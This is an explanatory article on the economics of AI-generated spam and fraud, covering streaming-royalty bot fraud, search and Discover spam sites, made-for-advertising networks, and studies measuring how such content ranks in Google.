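# AI-generated spam and get-rich-quick fraud: search spam, fake creators and farmed platform payments

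## What are AI spam and get-rich-quick fraud?

AI spam is material made with artificial intelligence and published in bulk, mainly to collect money or attention, with little value for its audience. It can be web pages, songs, videos, books, images or whole social media accounts. Most items earn very little, so spammers rely on volume. Get-rich-quick fraud overlaps with AI spam, but it always involves taking money by deceiving a person or company, for instance about who is answering a fan's messages or how much the buyer of a course can expect to earn.

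"AI slop" is a looser, popular term for low-quality AI-made content, whether or not it deceives anyone or breaks any rule. Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) and defined it as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity by AI. The definition doesn't depend on money or deceit, so the word covers everything from silly cat videos to content used in organised crime.

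*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a 60-second AI-made melodrama in which a ginger cat saves up for a ring, then loses his partner to a rich white cat with a luxury car. The video has drawn 186.5 million views. Many people would call it worthless, but it is legal, and nobody is likely to mistake it for footage of real cats. Li and Banks point out that a cartoonish humanoid animal also breaks no platform policy.

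A website owner who publishes thousands of machine-written pages to catch search traffic will not go to prison for this alone, but Google may rank the site lower or drop it from its results. Search-engine optimisation (SEO), which means shaping pages and links so that they rank higher in search results, is ordinary business. But Google's spam policies forbid "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. One of the policy's examples is using generative AI to produce many pages that add no value.

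In October 2026 a federal court sentenced Michael Smith of North Carolina to 18 months in prison for defrauding streaming platforms and musicians of royalties (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). From 2017 to 2024 Smith used thousands of fake accounts to stream songs he owned, most of them AI-generated, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud (Cowen, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors said he ran up to 10,000 fake accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million in royalties (Compton, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, 2026). This was fraud because streaming services pay for listening, and Smith faked the listening with software. If he had uploaded the same songs and waited for human listeners, he would probably have earned very little and committed no crime.

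### How the money arrives

The schemes draw on seven main sources of income.

- Adverts. An advertising network pays the owner of a site or channel a small sum when visitors see or click the adverts on it. A content farm is a site or channel that turns out cheap material in volume to earn this money.
- Affiliate commissions. A shop pays a publisher or creator for each sale that comes through their link. A product review can therefore earn money even if the reviewer has never touched the product.
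- Royalties. A streaming service divides a fixed sum, the royalty pool, among rights holders by their share of plays. Fake plays therefore take money from other musicians, which is why prosecutors counted musicians among Smith's victims.
- Platform bonuses. Social networks pay creators directly for popular posts. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program asked in August 2026 for at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days, Li and Banks report. The software developer Simon Willison, in *41 posts tagged "slop"*, summarises reporting from 2024 by the journalist Jason Koebler, who traced many of Facebook's AI images to individuals in countries like India and the Philippines. They were after Facebook's Creator Bonus Program, and get-rich-quick influencers on YouTube had given them the idea.
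- Subscriptions. Fans pay a regular fee for access to a creator's page. The creator may be a synthetic persona, an invented person whose images, voice or messages come from AI.
- Direct payments. Customers pay for a single picture, a private chat or a favour. This is the usual income from eWhoring, the criminological term for selling sexual images or chat while posing as the person shown.
- Courses. Somebody sells instructions for earning money in one of the other ways. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, mention widely available TikTok tutorials on making and monetising AI slop, and cite one whose title promises $10,000 a month. The seller of a course gets paid whether or not the method works.

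### The arithmetic

The same sum lies behind nearly all of these:

profit = (items made × audience per item × payment per view or sale) − cost

Generative AI reduces the number of views a spam article needs to break even. Suppose, for illustration, that adverts bring in $2 per thousand views. An article that costs $20 to write needs 10,000 views to break even, while one generated for a cent needs five. *Spam, junk … slop?* (2024), a Guardian article, likewise says that a handful of visits, reshares or clicks on adverts repays the cost of making the content.

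Cheaper production matters most where each item earns very little, because cost used to decide whether such items got made at all. For example, suppose an article will only ever have 50 readers and earns ten cents. If each such article costs $20 to produce, the publisher loses $19.90 on every one and soon gives up. If each costs one cent, the publisher makes nine cents, and 100,000 of them bring in a profit of $9,000. By contrast, cutting $20 from the cost of a piece of work that earns $5,000 raises the profit by less than half a per cent, and the producer would have made it anyway.

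*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) invokes the economic concept of "optimum product diversity", the balance between what a product is worth to its potential consumers and what it costs to produce. Most niche material that somebody would enjoy has too small an audience to justify the cost of making it. When that cost falls to nearly zero, serving tiny audiences becomes worthwhile, but so does spamming them, and the concept does not distinguish between the two.

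Schemes differ in how they try to raise revenue. A content farm produces more items, while Smith used bots to fake an audience. A person who poses as a model and charges fans for private messages raises the payment per customer, and may do well with only a few dozen customers. If enough people run the same scheme, they divide the same audience, and each person's return falls towards the cost of running it, which is the point of saturation.

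The formula also omits the effect on other people. *Spam, junk … slop?* compares slop with junk email because the time readers lose sorting through it far outweighs what its maker earns. The maker does not pay for that time, so has no reason to count it.

### Before generative AI

All of these businesses began without AI. In the 2000s and early 2010s, content farms paid freelancers small fees for articles on whatever people were searching for. Others copied existing articles and used "spinning" software to swap in synonyms so that search engines would treat the copies as new. nDash's *Is Scaled Content Hurting Your Rankings*, a company blog post and not the strongest source, lists spun articles and pages stuffed with search keywords as targets of Panda, an early change to Google's ranking algorithm. Google's current policies still list copying with substituted synonyms as an abuse. Google's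 *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) states that the rule on scaled content extended an older policy against automatically generated content, and that the new wording applied whether software, people or both had produced the pages.

Fake audiences and fake people also existed well before ChatGPT. Bot accounts, which are run by software but pass for human users, were already inflating play counts and followings. Smith's scheme started in 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release. People who posed as somebody else to sell sexual images could buy a ready-made pack of photographs and videos of one person, which gave them enough material to keep up the pretence with many customers.

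Cost used to limit this kind of spam. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, a review of the literature on the word "slop", cites a comparison with the hack writers of London's Grub Street in the 1700s, but notes that those writers were still limited by paper, typesetting and distribution. Spinning software needed no typesetter, but it had to steal an existing article and often produced garbled English. A language model needs no source article and writes fluently. Language models therefore made an existing trade cheaper and improved its output, though a drop in price this large can bring in people who would never have bothered before.

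### An early count of misuse

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google's DeepMind AI laboratory or its Jigsaw unit, made one of the first attempts to sort the misuse of generative AI by purpose. For *Generative AI Misuse*, they gathered media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a manual keyword search and a monitoring tool that draws on millions of sources, including social media, blogs and news outlets. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 191 cases. Two researchers independently read each report and noted the tactics in it. Where the reporting allowed, the team also recorded a single main goal for each case, which they describe as an educated guess.

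Influencing public opinion was the most common goal, at 27%, followed by making money from products and services at 21% and scams and fraud at 18%. Much of the money-making was content farming, in which private individuals, and occasionally small companies, produced low-quality articles, books and product adverts for sites such as Amazon and Etsy. Much of the rest was uglier, including the sale of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and paid services that "undress" people in photographs.

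Marchal and colleagues present the 21% as a share of reported cases, but it is a share of the tactics counted in their table (51 of 249). A case that involved both a fake persona and mass production was counted twice, so the share among the 191 cases could be higher or lower. The category also leaves out scams. The taxonomy treats scams as malicious by definition but classes money-making as "not inherently adversarial". AI spam and get-rich-quick fraud fall partly under both categories.

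Even if the 21% figure had no other problems, it would not measure prevalence, which is the true share of a defined population, such as all the songs uploaded to a service in a month, that is of a given kind. A media report counts as one case whether it concerns a single faked recording or a network of a thousand websites. Journalists also choose what to cover. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that sensational incidents probably crowd out dull ones and that covert operations may never reach the press. Spam is dull and works best when nobody notices it, so a count of news stories could easily understate it. The figures are best read as a record of what reporters noticed in 2023 and early 2024.

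### The dispute over "slop"

A count also needs an agreed definition, and "slop" does not have one. *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024) helped popularise the word by analogy with spam. Willison's test was whether material was mindlessly generated and then "thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". This test concerns people's conduct, whereas dictionary definitions concern the content itself, and MINT Research finds the same split in the academic literature. Under Willison's test, a competent but unreviewed report sent to a colleague may be slop, while an ugly picture that someone made for their own amusement is not.

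Reading a text closely does not settle whether it is slop. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, linguistics, computing and philosophy to define slop. Irrelevance, the feature they named most often, appeared in only nine of their answers. Three professional copy-editors then judged the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to questions. Their agreement on which texts were slop ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is much rarer than the other, but a measure that allows for this gave only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors agreed much more on where the faults were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with another's. Apparently people can object to the same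 passages and still disagree about whether the whole text is slop. Shaib and colleagues add that human writing can read as slop too.

Some researchers object to the contempt implied by the word "slop". Kommers and colleagues accept that slop is only superficially competent, takes little effort and can be mass-produced, but they argue that it serves a social function because people want more content than humans can supply. Their best-known example is a child who would love a video of their father dancing in his underwear, which AI can make without the father's cooperation. They also expect some slop to gain artistic recognition, as commercial kitsch did after critics dismissed it in the 1930s.

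Nishal and colleagues reply that the video of the dancing father doesn't fit the paper's own definition of slop, because a private joke made for one viewer is not mass-produced and plainly has something to communicate. They add that the argument from kitsch would defend email spam and clickbait equally well. Their larger objection is that platforms create demand by designing their services to keep people scrolling, so high viewing figures do not prove that slop meets a need. Their objection to the dancing father example seems right, and it matters here because nobody earns anything from that video. Unmet demand might explain some of the ginger cat's 186.5 million views, but it has no bearing on Smith's songs, which earned their royalties from plays by bots.

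Viewers are divided. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop". By far the largest group of coded remarks, 305, complained about defects in the content, from fused limbs to cruelty towards cartoon kittens. Another 68 expressed enjoyment, sometimes guilty. Several people who liked a particular video denied that it was slop, and some makers protested that the label ignored their work. The sample leaves out people who watch such videos but never use the phrase, and they may well be more numerous and more contented. *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, an essay that would drop the label, points out that even silly short videos succeed only if their makers understand what audiences want. Nishal and colleagues call for interviews and surveys to find out why people watch.

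## How does an AI search-spam site make money?

Search spam is web pages published mainly to attract visitors from search engines. Most of these sites make their money from adverts, so the owner must spend less to attract each visitor than the adverts earn from the visit. An imaginary site about houseplants illustrates the process from start to finish.

### From a list of questions to a finished site

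The owner starts with what people type into Google. A new site can't compete for "how to care for houseplants" because established gardening sites have covered it thoroughly. Far fewer people ask why one particular plant's leaves curl in winter, but fewer sites compete to answer that question. Twenty questions about each of 500 plants give the owner 10,000 queries.

The next step is a template that fixes the headings, length and tone of a page. A script inserts the plant and the question, and a language model writes the rest. Nagornov, Geles and Bader of DoubleVerify, a company that advertisers use to check where their adverts appear, describe a real system in *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (2026). They found a network of more than 200 supposedly independent lifestyle blogs, which they named AutoBait. Its operators had left their instructions to the AI exposed in the sites' code. The article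 template had blanks for the title, the length of the summary and the number of slides. Each slide cost about 4 cents to generate, so the longest articles, with 56 slides, cost about $2.24. Pages without a new picture for every paragraph can cost much less.

This takes little skill. For *We Tried to Replace 404 Media With AI*, a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media set up an automatic news blog that published dozens of fluent articles in a week. The experiment led the reporter to an industry of middlemen who had been trying to game Google with crude tricks for more than a decade.

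The operator then needs a domain for the pages. A newly registered one has no reputation, so some operators buy a domain that has lapsed, hoping that old links from respectable sites will still help it rank. Search Engine Journal's *Why Google's Spam Problem Is Getting Worse*, an opinion piece by the SEO director of the *Telegraph*, gives the example of a London road-safety website. Its buyer turned it into a single page recommending betting sites outside GamStop, the British scheme that lets problem gamblers bar themselves from betting online. Google's policies forbid this use of expired domains, and the article describes such sites as short-term ventures.

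Google's software must also find the new pages and add them to its index, the stored collection it uses to answer searches. It leaves out many pages, and most of those it adds rank too low for anybody to see.

If a site attracts visitors, its owner can show them adverts or send them to a shop through affiliate links. The owner can also make money without readers through "backlinking", which means placing links that raise the ranking of other people's sites. Press Gazette found that the creators of French AI-written news sites were largely SEO specialists who earned money from either adverts or backlinking.

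### Why well-known brands pay for it

When someone opens one of the houseplant pages, code in the page alerts a supply-side platform, which is software that sells advert space for publishers. The platform sends out a bid request describing the space and its page. Demand-side platforms, which buy space for advertisers, reply with bids, and the winning advert appears a fraction of a second later. A bank that wants to reach homeowners over 50 may have specified that audience in its buying software and given little thought to which websites would show its adverts. *Welcome to the Hellhole of Programmatic Advertising* cites a study for an advertisers' trade association in which the average campaign for a mass-market product ran on 44,000 websites, more than an advertiser's staff would read.

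Advertisers use the term "made-for-advertising" for sites built to sell advert space with little regard for readers. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining made-for-advertising*, points out that nothing in a bid request identifies such a site. The visitors are mostly human, the adverts are visible and the articles are rarely offensive, so filters for bots or obscenity let these sites through.

Made-for-advertising sites are also cheap for advertisers. The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, studied $123 million of spending by 21 of its members between September 2022 and January 2023. By Rijo's account, these sites took 21% of the adverts shown but only 15% of the money. That is roughly $2.50 per thousand adverts, against $3.70 on other sites, so software that buys adverts to get the most views per dollar will tend to favour them. ChatGPT came out in the middle of the study period,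 so the market for worthless pages was already large before generative AI made them cheap to produce.

Fortune (2023) describes a study in which no advertiser had made-for-advertising sites on its list of approved media, yet 14% of their advertising money went to such sites. This is partly because many brands refuse to advertise beside certain words. That keeps their ads off much serious news, while some made-for-advertising sites use AI to write articles without those words.

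Adverts for big brands can appear beside false stories. In October 2025 an AI-written site called "News 24" falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found adverts for Expedia, AT&T and other household names beside the story. In a 2023 check of AI-written sites, NewsGuard traced 356 of 393 adverts for big brands to Google Ads. A high share is unsurprising because Google is the largest network of its kind, but it means Google can earn money from the spam its search engineers are trying to remove.

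Advertisers who pay attention seem able to avoid most of these sites. KampaignLab's *Ad Fraud and Made-for-Advertising Sites* (2026) reports that audited advertisers cut the share of their spending that went to such sites from 15% to under 1%, even as the supply of these sites grew. This is weak evidence because KampaignLab is a marketing blog, and audited companies are probably more careful than other advertisers.

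### A worked example

All the figures for the houseplant site are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation. Its 10,000 pages cost 2 cents each, or $200 in total. If 3% of them rank well enough in Google to draw 50 visits a month each, those 300 pages bring in 15,000 visits a month. At $5 in advertising revenue per thousand visits, the site earns $75 a month.

Whether that is a good investment depends on how long it lasts.

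| Months before the site loses its visitors | Advert income | Profit after paying for the pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 | −$125 |
| 2 | $150 | −$50 |
| 3 | $225 | $25 |
| 6 | $450 | $250 |
| 12 | $900 | $700 |
| 24 | $1,800 | $1,600 |

The site breaks even after 2.7 months. Adding $20 for a domain and $5 a month for hosting extends that to just over three months. With human writers at $20 a page, the same site would cost $200,000 and take 222 years to break even.

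Owners can't predict when Google will drop a particular site, so they have to work with averages. Suppose a site has a one-in-five chance of losing its traffic at the end of each month. On average it will last five months, earn $375 and make a profit of $175, ignoring the domain and hosting. If the monthly risk exceeds 37.5%, the average site earns less than the $200 it cost. To make the business unprofitable, Google therefore has to catch spam sites quickly, but it doesn't have to catch all of them.

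A profit of $175 is poor pay for even a couple of days' work, so operators automate the work and run many sites. An operator with 100 sites would take in $7,500 a month, spend $4,000 replacing the 20 that die, and keep $3,500. The assumed traffic may be far too high, though. *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* reports a test in which 20 AI-written sites together received 1,381 clicks from Google in 16 months, worth about $7 at the rate used here.

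### Buying the visitors

An operator can pay for visitors instead of waiting for Google to send them. In an illustration by Rijo, a site owner pays 5 cents for each click from a social network. Each visitor views eight pages of a slideshow with six adverts per page, or 48 adverts in total. At $1.50 per thousand adverts, the visit brings in 7.2 cents and leaves a margin of 2.2 cents, or $2,200 a day on 100,000 visitors.

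This is $72 per thousand visits, more than 14 times the income assumed for the houseplant site, and it explains the unusual format of AutoBait's articles. Nagornov and colleagues found up to eight advert banners on each slide, which changed every few seconds. The template put the most alarming slides first to catch people scrolling through a feed. A site that buys its visitors depends less on Google's rankings, but it does depend on the price of adverts. In Rijo's example, the owner starts losing money when that price falls below about $1.04 per thousand.

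Site operators can use generative AI to make the adverts that draw visitors, as well as the pages themselves. W&V's *KI-Slop wird zur Falle für digitale Mediabudgets* (2026), an article in a German advertising trade magazine, covers a network that DoubleVerify named DreamScheme. Its adverts showed mobile users AI-made pictures of women and promised them a virtual girlfriend they could design. People who clicked landed on made-for-advertising pages.

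Some operators don't need human visitors. *Read This Before You Buy That TV Streaming Stick* describes cheap television devices that pose as mobile phones and click on adverts on AI-generated websites without their owners' knowledge. Faking an audience for worthless content is fraud, as it was with Michael Smith's music bots.

### Where the material comes from

A site can take ideas for pages from a competitor, which saves it the slow work of finding out what people want to know. In November 2023 the SEO entrepreneur Jake Ward boasted on X of an "SEO heist". He had taken the list of pages on a rival site, turned their addresses into titles and used AI to produce about 1,800 articles, which he said had drawn 3.6 million visits.

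Directories provide another ready-made list. A table of dentists or restaurants contains names, addresses and opening hours, and a language model can expand each row into several paragraphs. These make the page look fuller than the table but add no information, because the writer knows nothing else about the place.

Obituary spam relies on speed. When somebody dies, friends and relatives search for the name, often before the family has published anything, so spammers quickly post a notice assembled from scraps of information. In early 2024 The Verge reported on obituary sites that had announced the deaths of a woman and a man close to her, when only the woman had died.

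News is the richest source of material to copy, since other people produce more of it every day. In January 2024, 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* documented AI-written copies of other outlets' stories in Google News. Google replied that it tried to deal with spam but did not focus on whether a person or an AI had written an article. Some operators also imitate a publisher's name. DoubleVerify found a network, which it called Synthetic Echo, of more than 200 mostly AI-written sites with addresses such as espn24.co.uk.

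Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, found that Brown Brothers Media bought established online publications and filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Buying a publication costs far more than registering a domain, but the buyer also gets a reputation that took years to build. The company had claimed more than 50 million page views a month in 2025. Their follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026), reports that most of the traffic seemed to come from Google. Titles such as *Space Daily* and *VegOut* often filled the top of Google News's personalised page with slight variations on one story. The company stopped publishing within two weeks of the first article.

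### Google Discover

Discover is a personalised feed of articles that Google shows on Android phones and in new Chrome tabs. People see the articles without searching, so an operator who targets Discover does not need to guess what they will look up. A startling headline may be enough, and it only has to work for a day or so.

Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French online outlet Next, began noticing news sites with non-existent reporters in early 2024. His list of such sites grew from about 75 in May 2024 to 15,000 in French alone by July 2026, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). Fewer than 300 publishers, mostly one-person or very small businesses, had launched over three-quarters of them. Manach saw one SEO specialist publish thousands of articles a day, some of which falsely accused supermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat. In the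 summer of 2025, AI-generated sites made up almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Google Discover recommended most.

The best measurement of their audience comes from *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025). It uses browsing records from a panel of 20,000 people run by Krug's employer, the French company Médiamétrie. The news site Next supplied a list of 251 sites that it considered wholly or partly AI-generated and that had appeared among Discover's top 1,000. In October 2025 the sites reached 15.7 million people, about a quarter of the French population. In 77% of visits, the visitor had been on a Google service just before. This is weaker evidence that AI-generated sites depend on Google than it seems, because Krug and Manach picked sites that had succeeded on Discover.

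The sites reached a quarter of the population, but most of these people left quickly. On an average day, 1.7 million people visited the sites and spent 75 seconds on them, while 17.3 million visited French news sites and spent over 11 minutes there. In total, people spent about 1% as much time on the AI-generated sites as on news sites. Short visits matter less to an owner who relies on adverts than they would to a newspaper, since an advert can earn money in the few seconds before a disappointed reader leaves.

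Manach told Jordaan that two publishers had earned more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site on Discover. At the $5 per thousand page views used above, that would take 400 million page views, or about 133 million a month. All the measured French sites together received roughly that many. The claim is possible, because adverts aimed at Americans can pay several times that rate, but such earnings would be extraordinary. In the French sample, 87% of sites had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month.

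Other operators use Discover to find victims. In *Pushpaganda Manipulates Google Discovery Feeds with AI-Generated Content to Spread Malicious Notifications*, Abel, Parthasarathy and colleagues describe a network of 113 domains with AI-generated stories about government payments and impossibly good $100 phones. The sites asked visitors for permission to send notifications, then sent fake alerts about arrest warrants and missed calls from "Mom". Clicking an alert opened another of the network's pages, with more adverts. The researchers work for HUMAN, a company that sells protection against advertising fraud. HUMAN gave Google the list of domains, and Google confirmed that it had deployed a fix.

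### How the industry counts the sites

The organisations that publish counts use different definitions, and two of them sell a remedy.

| Who counts | What they count | Result | What they offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleVerify | Domains with low-quality AI-generated content | More than five times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier | AI SlopStopper, a paid service that keeps adverts off such sites |
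| NewsGuard | News and information sites with substantial, undisclosed AI content that readers would take for human work | 3,006 in March 2026; 3,749 by July | A paid data feed for advertisers and platforms |
| Manach, for Next | News sites wholly or partly generated by AI | More than 15,000 in French and about 1,500 in English by July 2026 | A free browser extension that warns readers |

According to DoubleVerify figures reported in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), traffic to AI slop sites quadrupled in a year. If the number of sites grew more than fivefold over the same period, the average site lost at least a fifth of its visitors, which would be consistent with saturation. Monthly advert requests to AI slop pages grew to about four and a half times their earlier level, from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September.

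An advert request only offers space for sale, and the site earns nothing unless somebody buys it. Totals from different companies also can't be compared directly. Abel and colleagues saw about 240 million bid requests from 113 domains in one week, more than DoubleVerify counted on all AI slop pages in all of January. Each company sees only part of the market, and one empty space can generate requests to many buyers. DoubleVerify's series is therefore better evidence of growth than of size, and some of the growth may come from better detection.

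NewsGuard has been counting AI-generated news sites for longer, and The Star's *AI chatbots have been used to create hundreds of news websites* (2023) puts its June 2023 total at just over 125. In March 2026 NewsGuard said the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. The July figure in Jordaan implies growth of fewer than 200 a month, unless that figure was already some weeks old.

The definition also varies slightly. NewsGuard's announcement of its data feed lists three criteria, while its public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), also requires strong evidence that nobody properly checks the articles before publication. Both give a total of 3,006 sites. That total includes 358 sites that NewsGuard links to a pro-Russian influence operation, so about 12% of the list probably exists for propaganda rather than advertising money.

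Manach's French list is four times as long as NewsGuard's for 16 languages. Manach avoids AI detectors because they make errors, and instead checks who owns a site, whether its journalists exist and how much they publish. The list also includes sites that are only partly AI-generated and large networks built to supply links, at least one of which has more than 10,000 sites. One owner can therefore add thousands of sites to the count without adding many readers.

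## Does AI spam succeed in Google's search results?

Google's index contains plenty of AI spam, but most of it seems to rank too low for anyone to find. Some reaches the first page of results, often for only a few months. Whether that is long enough to make money depends on how many visitors the pages attract.

### What Google forbids

Google doesn't forbid AI text. Under its policy on scaled content abuse, introduced in March 2024, it judges pages by their purpose. For example, a railway company that uses software to produce a timetable page for each of its 2,500 stations should comply, because travellers need the timetables. Someone else who published 2,500 pages of padding about the same stations, just to attract people searching for them, would break the policy even if freelancers wrote every word.

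Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) explains that it was no longer always clear whether automation had produced a page. Google chose this test for that reason, since it can now act without proving that a machine wrote anything. But Google can't observe a publisher's purpose, so it has to infer it from the pages. Most of the examples in its current policy are things a reviewer could see, such as text stitched together from other websites or stuffed with search keywords until it makes little sense. Another example is spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are, which fits AutoBait's network of blogs.

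### How Google enforces the rule

Google relies mostly on automatic systems to find spam, including an AI system called SpamBrain. It announces a "spam update" when it makes a notable improvement to these systems, but they run all the time, so a site can lose its ranking on any day. If the owner cleans up the site, the systems may take months to detect the change.

Google's staff also review some sites by hand and can impose a penalty called a manual action. Google then notifies the owner through Search Console, its service that shows owners how their sites perform in search, and the owner can ask for reconsideration.

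Google's public log lists four spam updates in 2026, up from one in 2025. They began on March 24, June 24, August 18 and September 24. The first took less than 20 hours to roll out, the next two took two to three days each, and the last took almost two weeks. Rijo (2026), in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*, notes that Google did not disclose which sites or how many searches the September update affected. The August update added no new types of spam policy, according to Search Engine Journal (2026), though Google had clarified in May that its rules also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search.

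Spam sites can also lose visitors in a "core update", a broad revision of how Google ranks all kinds of pages. The latest ran from November 10 to November 24 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out*), and Google has already announced another for December (Gabe, 2026, *Twas The Core Before Core*).

### Google's figures and an outside check

Google (2023) reported that more than 99% of visits from Search in 2022 were free of spam. This figure counts visits, so spam pages that nobody opens don't affect it. It also depends on Google's judgement of what is spam, and it mostly predates ChatGPT. SpamBrain detected five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, but that could mean better detection, more spam or both.

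After its March 2024 changes, Google reported 45% less "low-quality, unoriginal content" in search results, compared with the 40% reduction it had expected. The 45% includes the effect of work that began in 2022, and Google did not say in its announcement how it measured the reduction or how much of this content remained.

At about the same time, researchers from Leipzig and Weimar independently tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, *Is Google Getting Worse?*, 2024). Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of those in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. Google's updates improved the results, but the effect was mostly temporary. The researchers did not try to identify AI text, and product reviews attract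 more spammers than most subjects because they can earn affiliate commissions. The study is best read as a record of how well commercial spam was already doing when AI text began to arrive in bulk.

### An experiment with 2,000 articles

The most direct test of cheap AI pages comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells SEO software. *How AI-generated content performs in search* (Khromova, 2026) describes how its team registered 20 new domains, each on a different subject, such as pets or law, and published 100 articles on each in November 2024. Every article answered a "how to" question, and people searched Google for the average question only 106 times a month. SE Ranking's own AI Writer produced each article in one click. The team gave Google a list of the pages but didn't edit the articles, add pictures or seek links from other websites.

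Google indexed 1,419 of the 2,000 pages, or 71%, within 36 days. In that time the pages appeared in search results about 122,000 times and received 244 clicks. Each appearance is called an impression, whether or not anybody noticed the page.

The articles already ranked in Google's top 100 desktop results for about 28% of the 2,000 questions they targeted. With ten results to a page, a top-100 ranking can be as low as the bottom of page ten. Only 18 questions had a top-ten ranking, and ten of those belonged to the finance site.

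Around three months after publication, the share of pages in the top 100 fell to 3%. Dividing Khromova's running totals into periods gives these monthly averages for all 20 sites together:

| Time since publication | Impressions per month | Clicks per month |
|---|---|---|
| First 2.5 months | 211,000 | 313 |
| 2.5 to 6 months | 51,000 | 80 |
| 6 to 16 months | 39,000 | 32 |

The fall came around February 3, 2025. Google logged no updates between late December 2024 and March 13, 2025, so its everyday systems probably caused it. According to an earlier account by SE Ranking, quoted in PPC Land's *SE Ranking study shows AI content disappears from search after 3 months*, every article dropped out of the results that day. The later figure of 3% corrects this, but the fall was still sudden and affected sites on 20 unrelated subjects. Google may have recognised the sites as a batch, because they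 shared a design, a publication date and an AI writer. It may equally have ended a trial period that it gives to any new site, which is closer to Khromova's own explanation.

Google mostly demoted the pages without removing them, and about 67% were still in its index after 16 months. The health and finance sites were exceptions. Google had indexed all or nearly all of their pages in the first month, but only 14 health pages and nine finance pages remained by the end, according to *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*, an article by SE Ranking's marketing chief. Google applies stricter standards to subjects where bad advice can harm readers' health or finances.

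The spam update of August 2025 then briefly helped about 1,000 unedited AI articles. Ten of the 20 sites appeared in more searches for about two weeks, and the share of pages in the top 100 rose to 20%. Six of the ten soon fell back, while four kept a slight improvement. Perhaps the update removed worse pages that had ranked above theirs.

### What the experiment leaves open

SE Ranking had no comparison group of human-written articles on equally new domains. New sites without links from other sites tend to rank poorly whoever writes them, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure was due to the AI text. Twenty more domains with 100 human-written articles each would have helped answer this, but at $20 an article they would have cost $40,000.

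The company also published six AI-drafted articles on its own established blog between June and September 2024, after its staff had edited them. By the end of July 2025 they had received about 2,400 clicks, and three ranked in the top ten. That is roughly 400 clicks per article, compared with 0.7 for the articles on the new domains over a longer period. But one blog article received 70% of the clicks, and the editing, the site's reputation or the different subjects could each account for much of the gap.

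SE Ranking sells an AI writer and tools for improving what it writes, so it benefits from concluding that AI drafts need further work. But it also reported a poor result for its own product's unedited output, which makes the basic figures easier to believe.

In early March 2026 the team added new AI articles to eight of the old sites. *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* reports that the business site's monthly impressions had risen from 458 to 7,750 by March 13, mostly on its older pages. Impressions rose 19-fold on both the law and science sites, to 356 and 633 respectively. If this lasts, an owner could revive a failing site for a few dollars. But the article highlights only three of the eight sites, and impressions alone don't earn money. At the experiment's overall click rate, 7,750 impressions would bring about ten visitors.

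### AI text on pages that already rank

Ahrefs, another seller of SEO software, started from Google's results instead. *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) combines three samples, all scored with Ahrefs' own AI detector. The detector needs at least 350 words to estimate how much of a page's text is AI-made. All detectors make errors, and Law gives no error rate for this one.

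The first sample came from the top ten results of 100,000 searches in June 2026 and contained about 150,000 pages with enough text. The second contained about 100,000 pages from Ahrefs' database, each from a different domain, and was used to check whether Google had indexed them.

| Share of a page's text judged AI-made | Share of pages in positions 1–3 | Share of such pages that Google had indexed |
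|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 54.7% | 49.3% |
| 20–50% | 27.5% | 43.4% |
| 50–80% | 8.8% | 40.7% |
| 80% or more | 9.0% | 40.4% |

Pages with at least 80% AI text made up 8.4% of results in first place and 11.7% in tenth, a small difference. If Google blocked all pages it judged to be AI-written, these mostly AI pages would be much rarer throughout the top ten.

It's harder to say whether 9% is a lot. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites an estimate by Graphite, an SEO firm, that AI and people were producing new articles in roughly equal numbers. AI pages are scarce among the top results by comparison, but the comparison is imperfect because Graphite counted only new articles, while many pages in Google's results are years old.

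Law's third sample has 80,861 pages with Search Console data. Pages with less than half AI text received two to three times as many impressions as pages with more. Law found no sudden collapse among the heavily AI-written pages, either from June 2025 to January 2026 or from January to June 2026. Law concludes that Google punishes poor content and that AI text is often poor, but acknowledges that sites with a lot of AI text may also be newer or less established.

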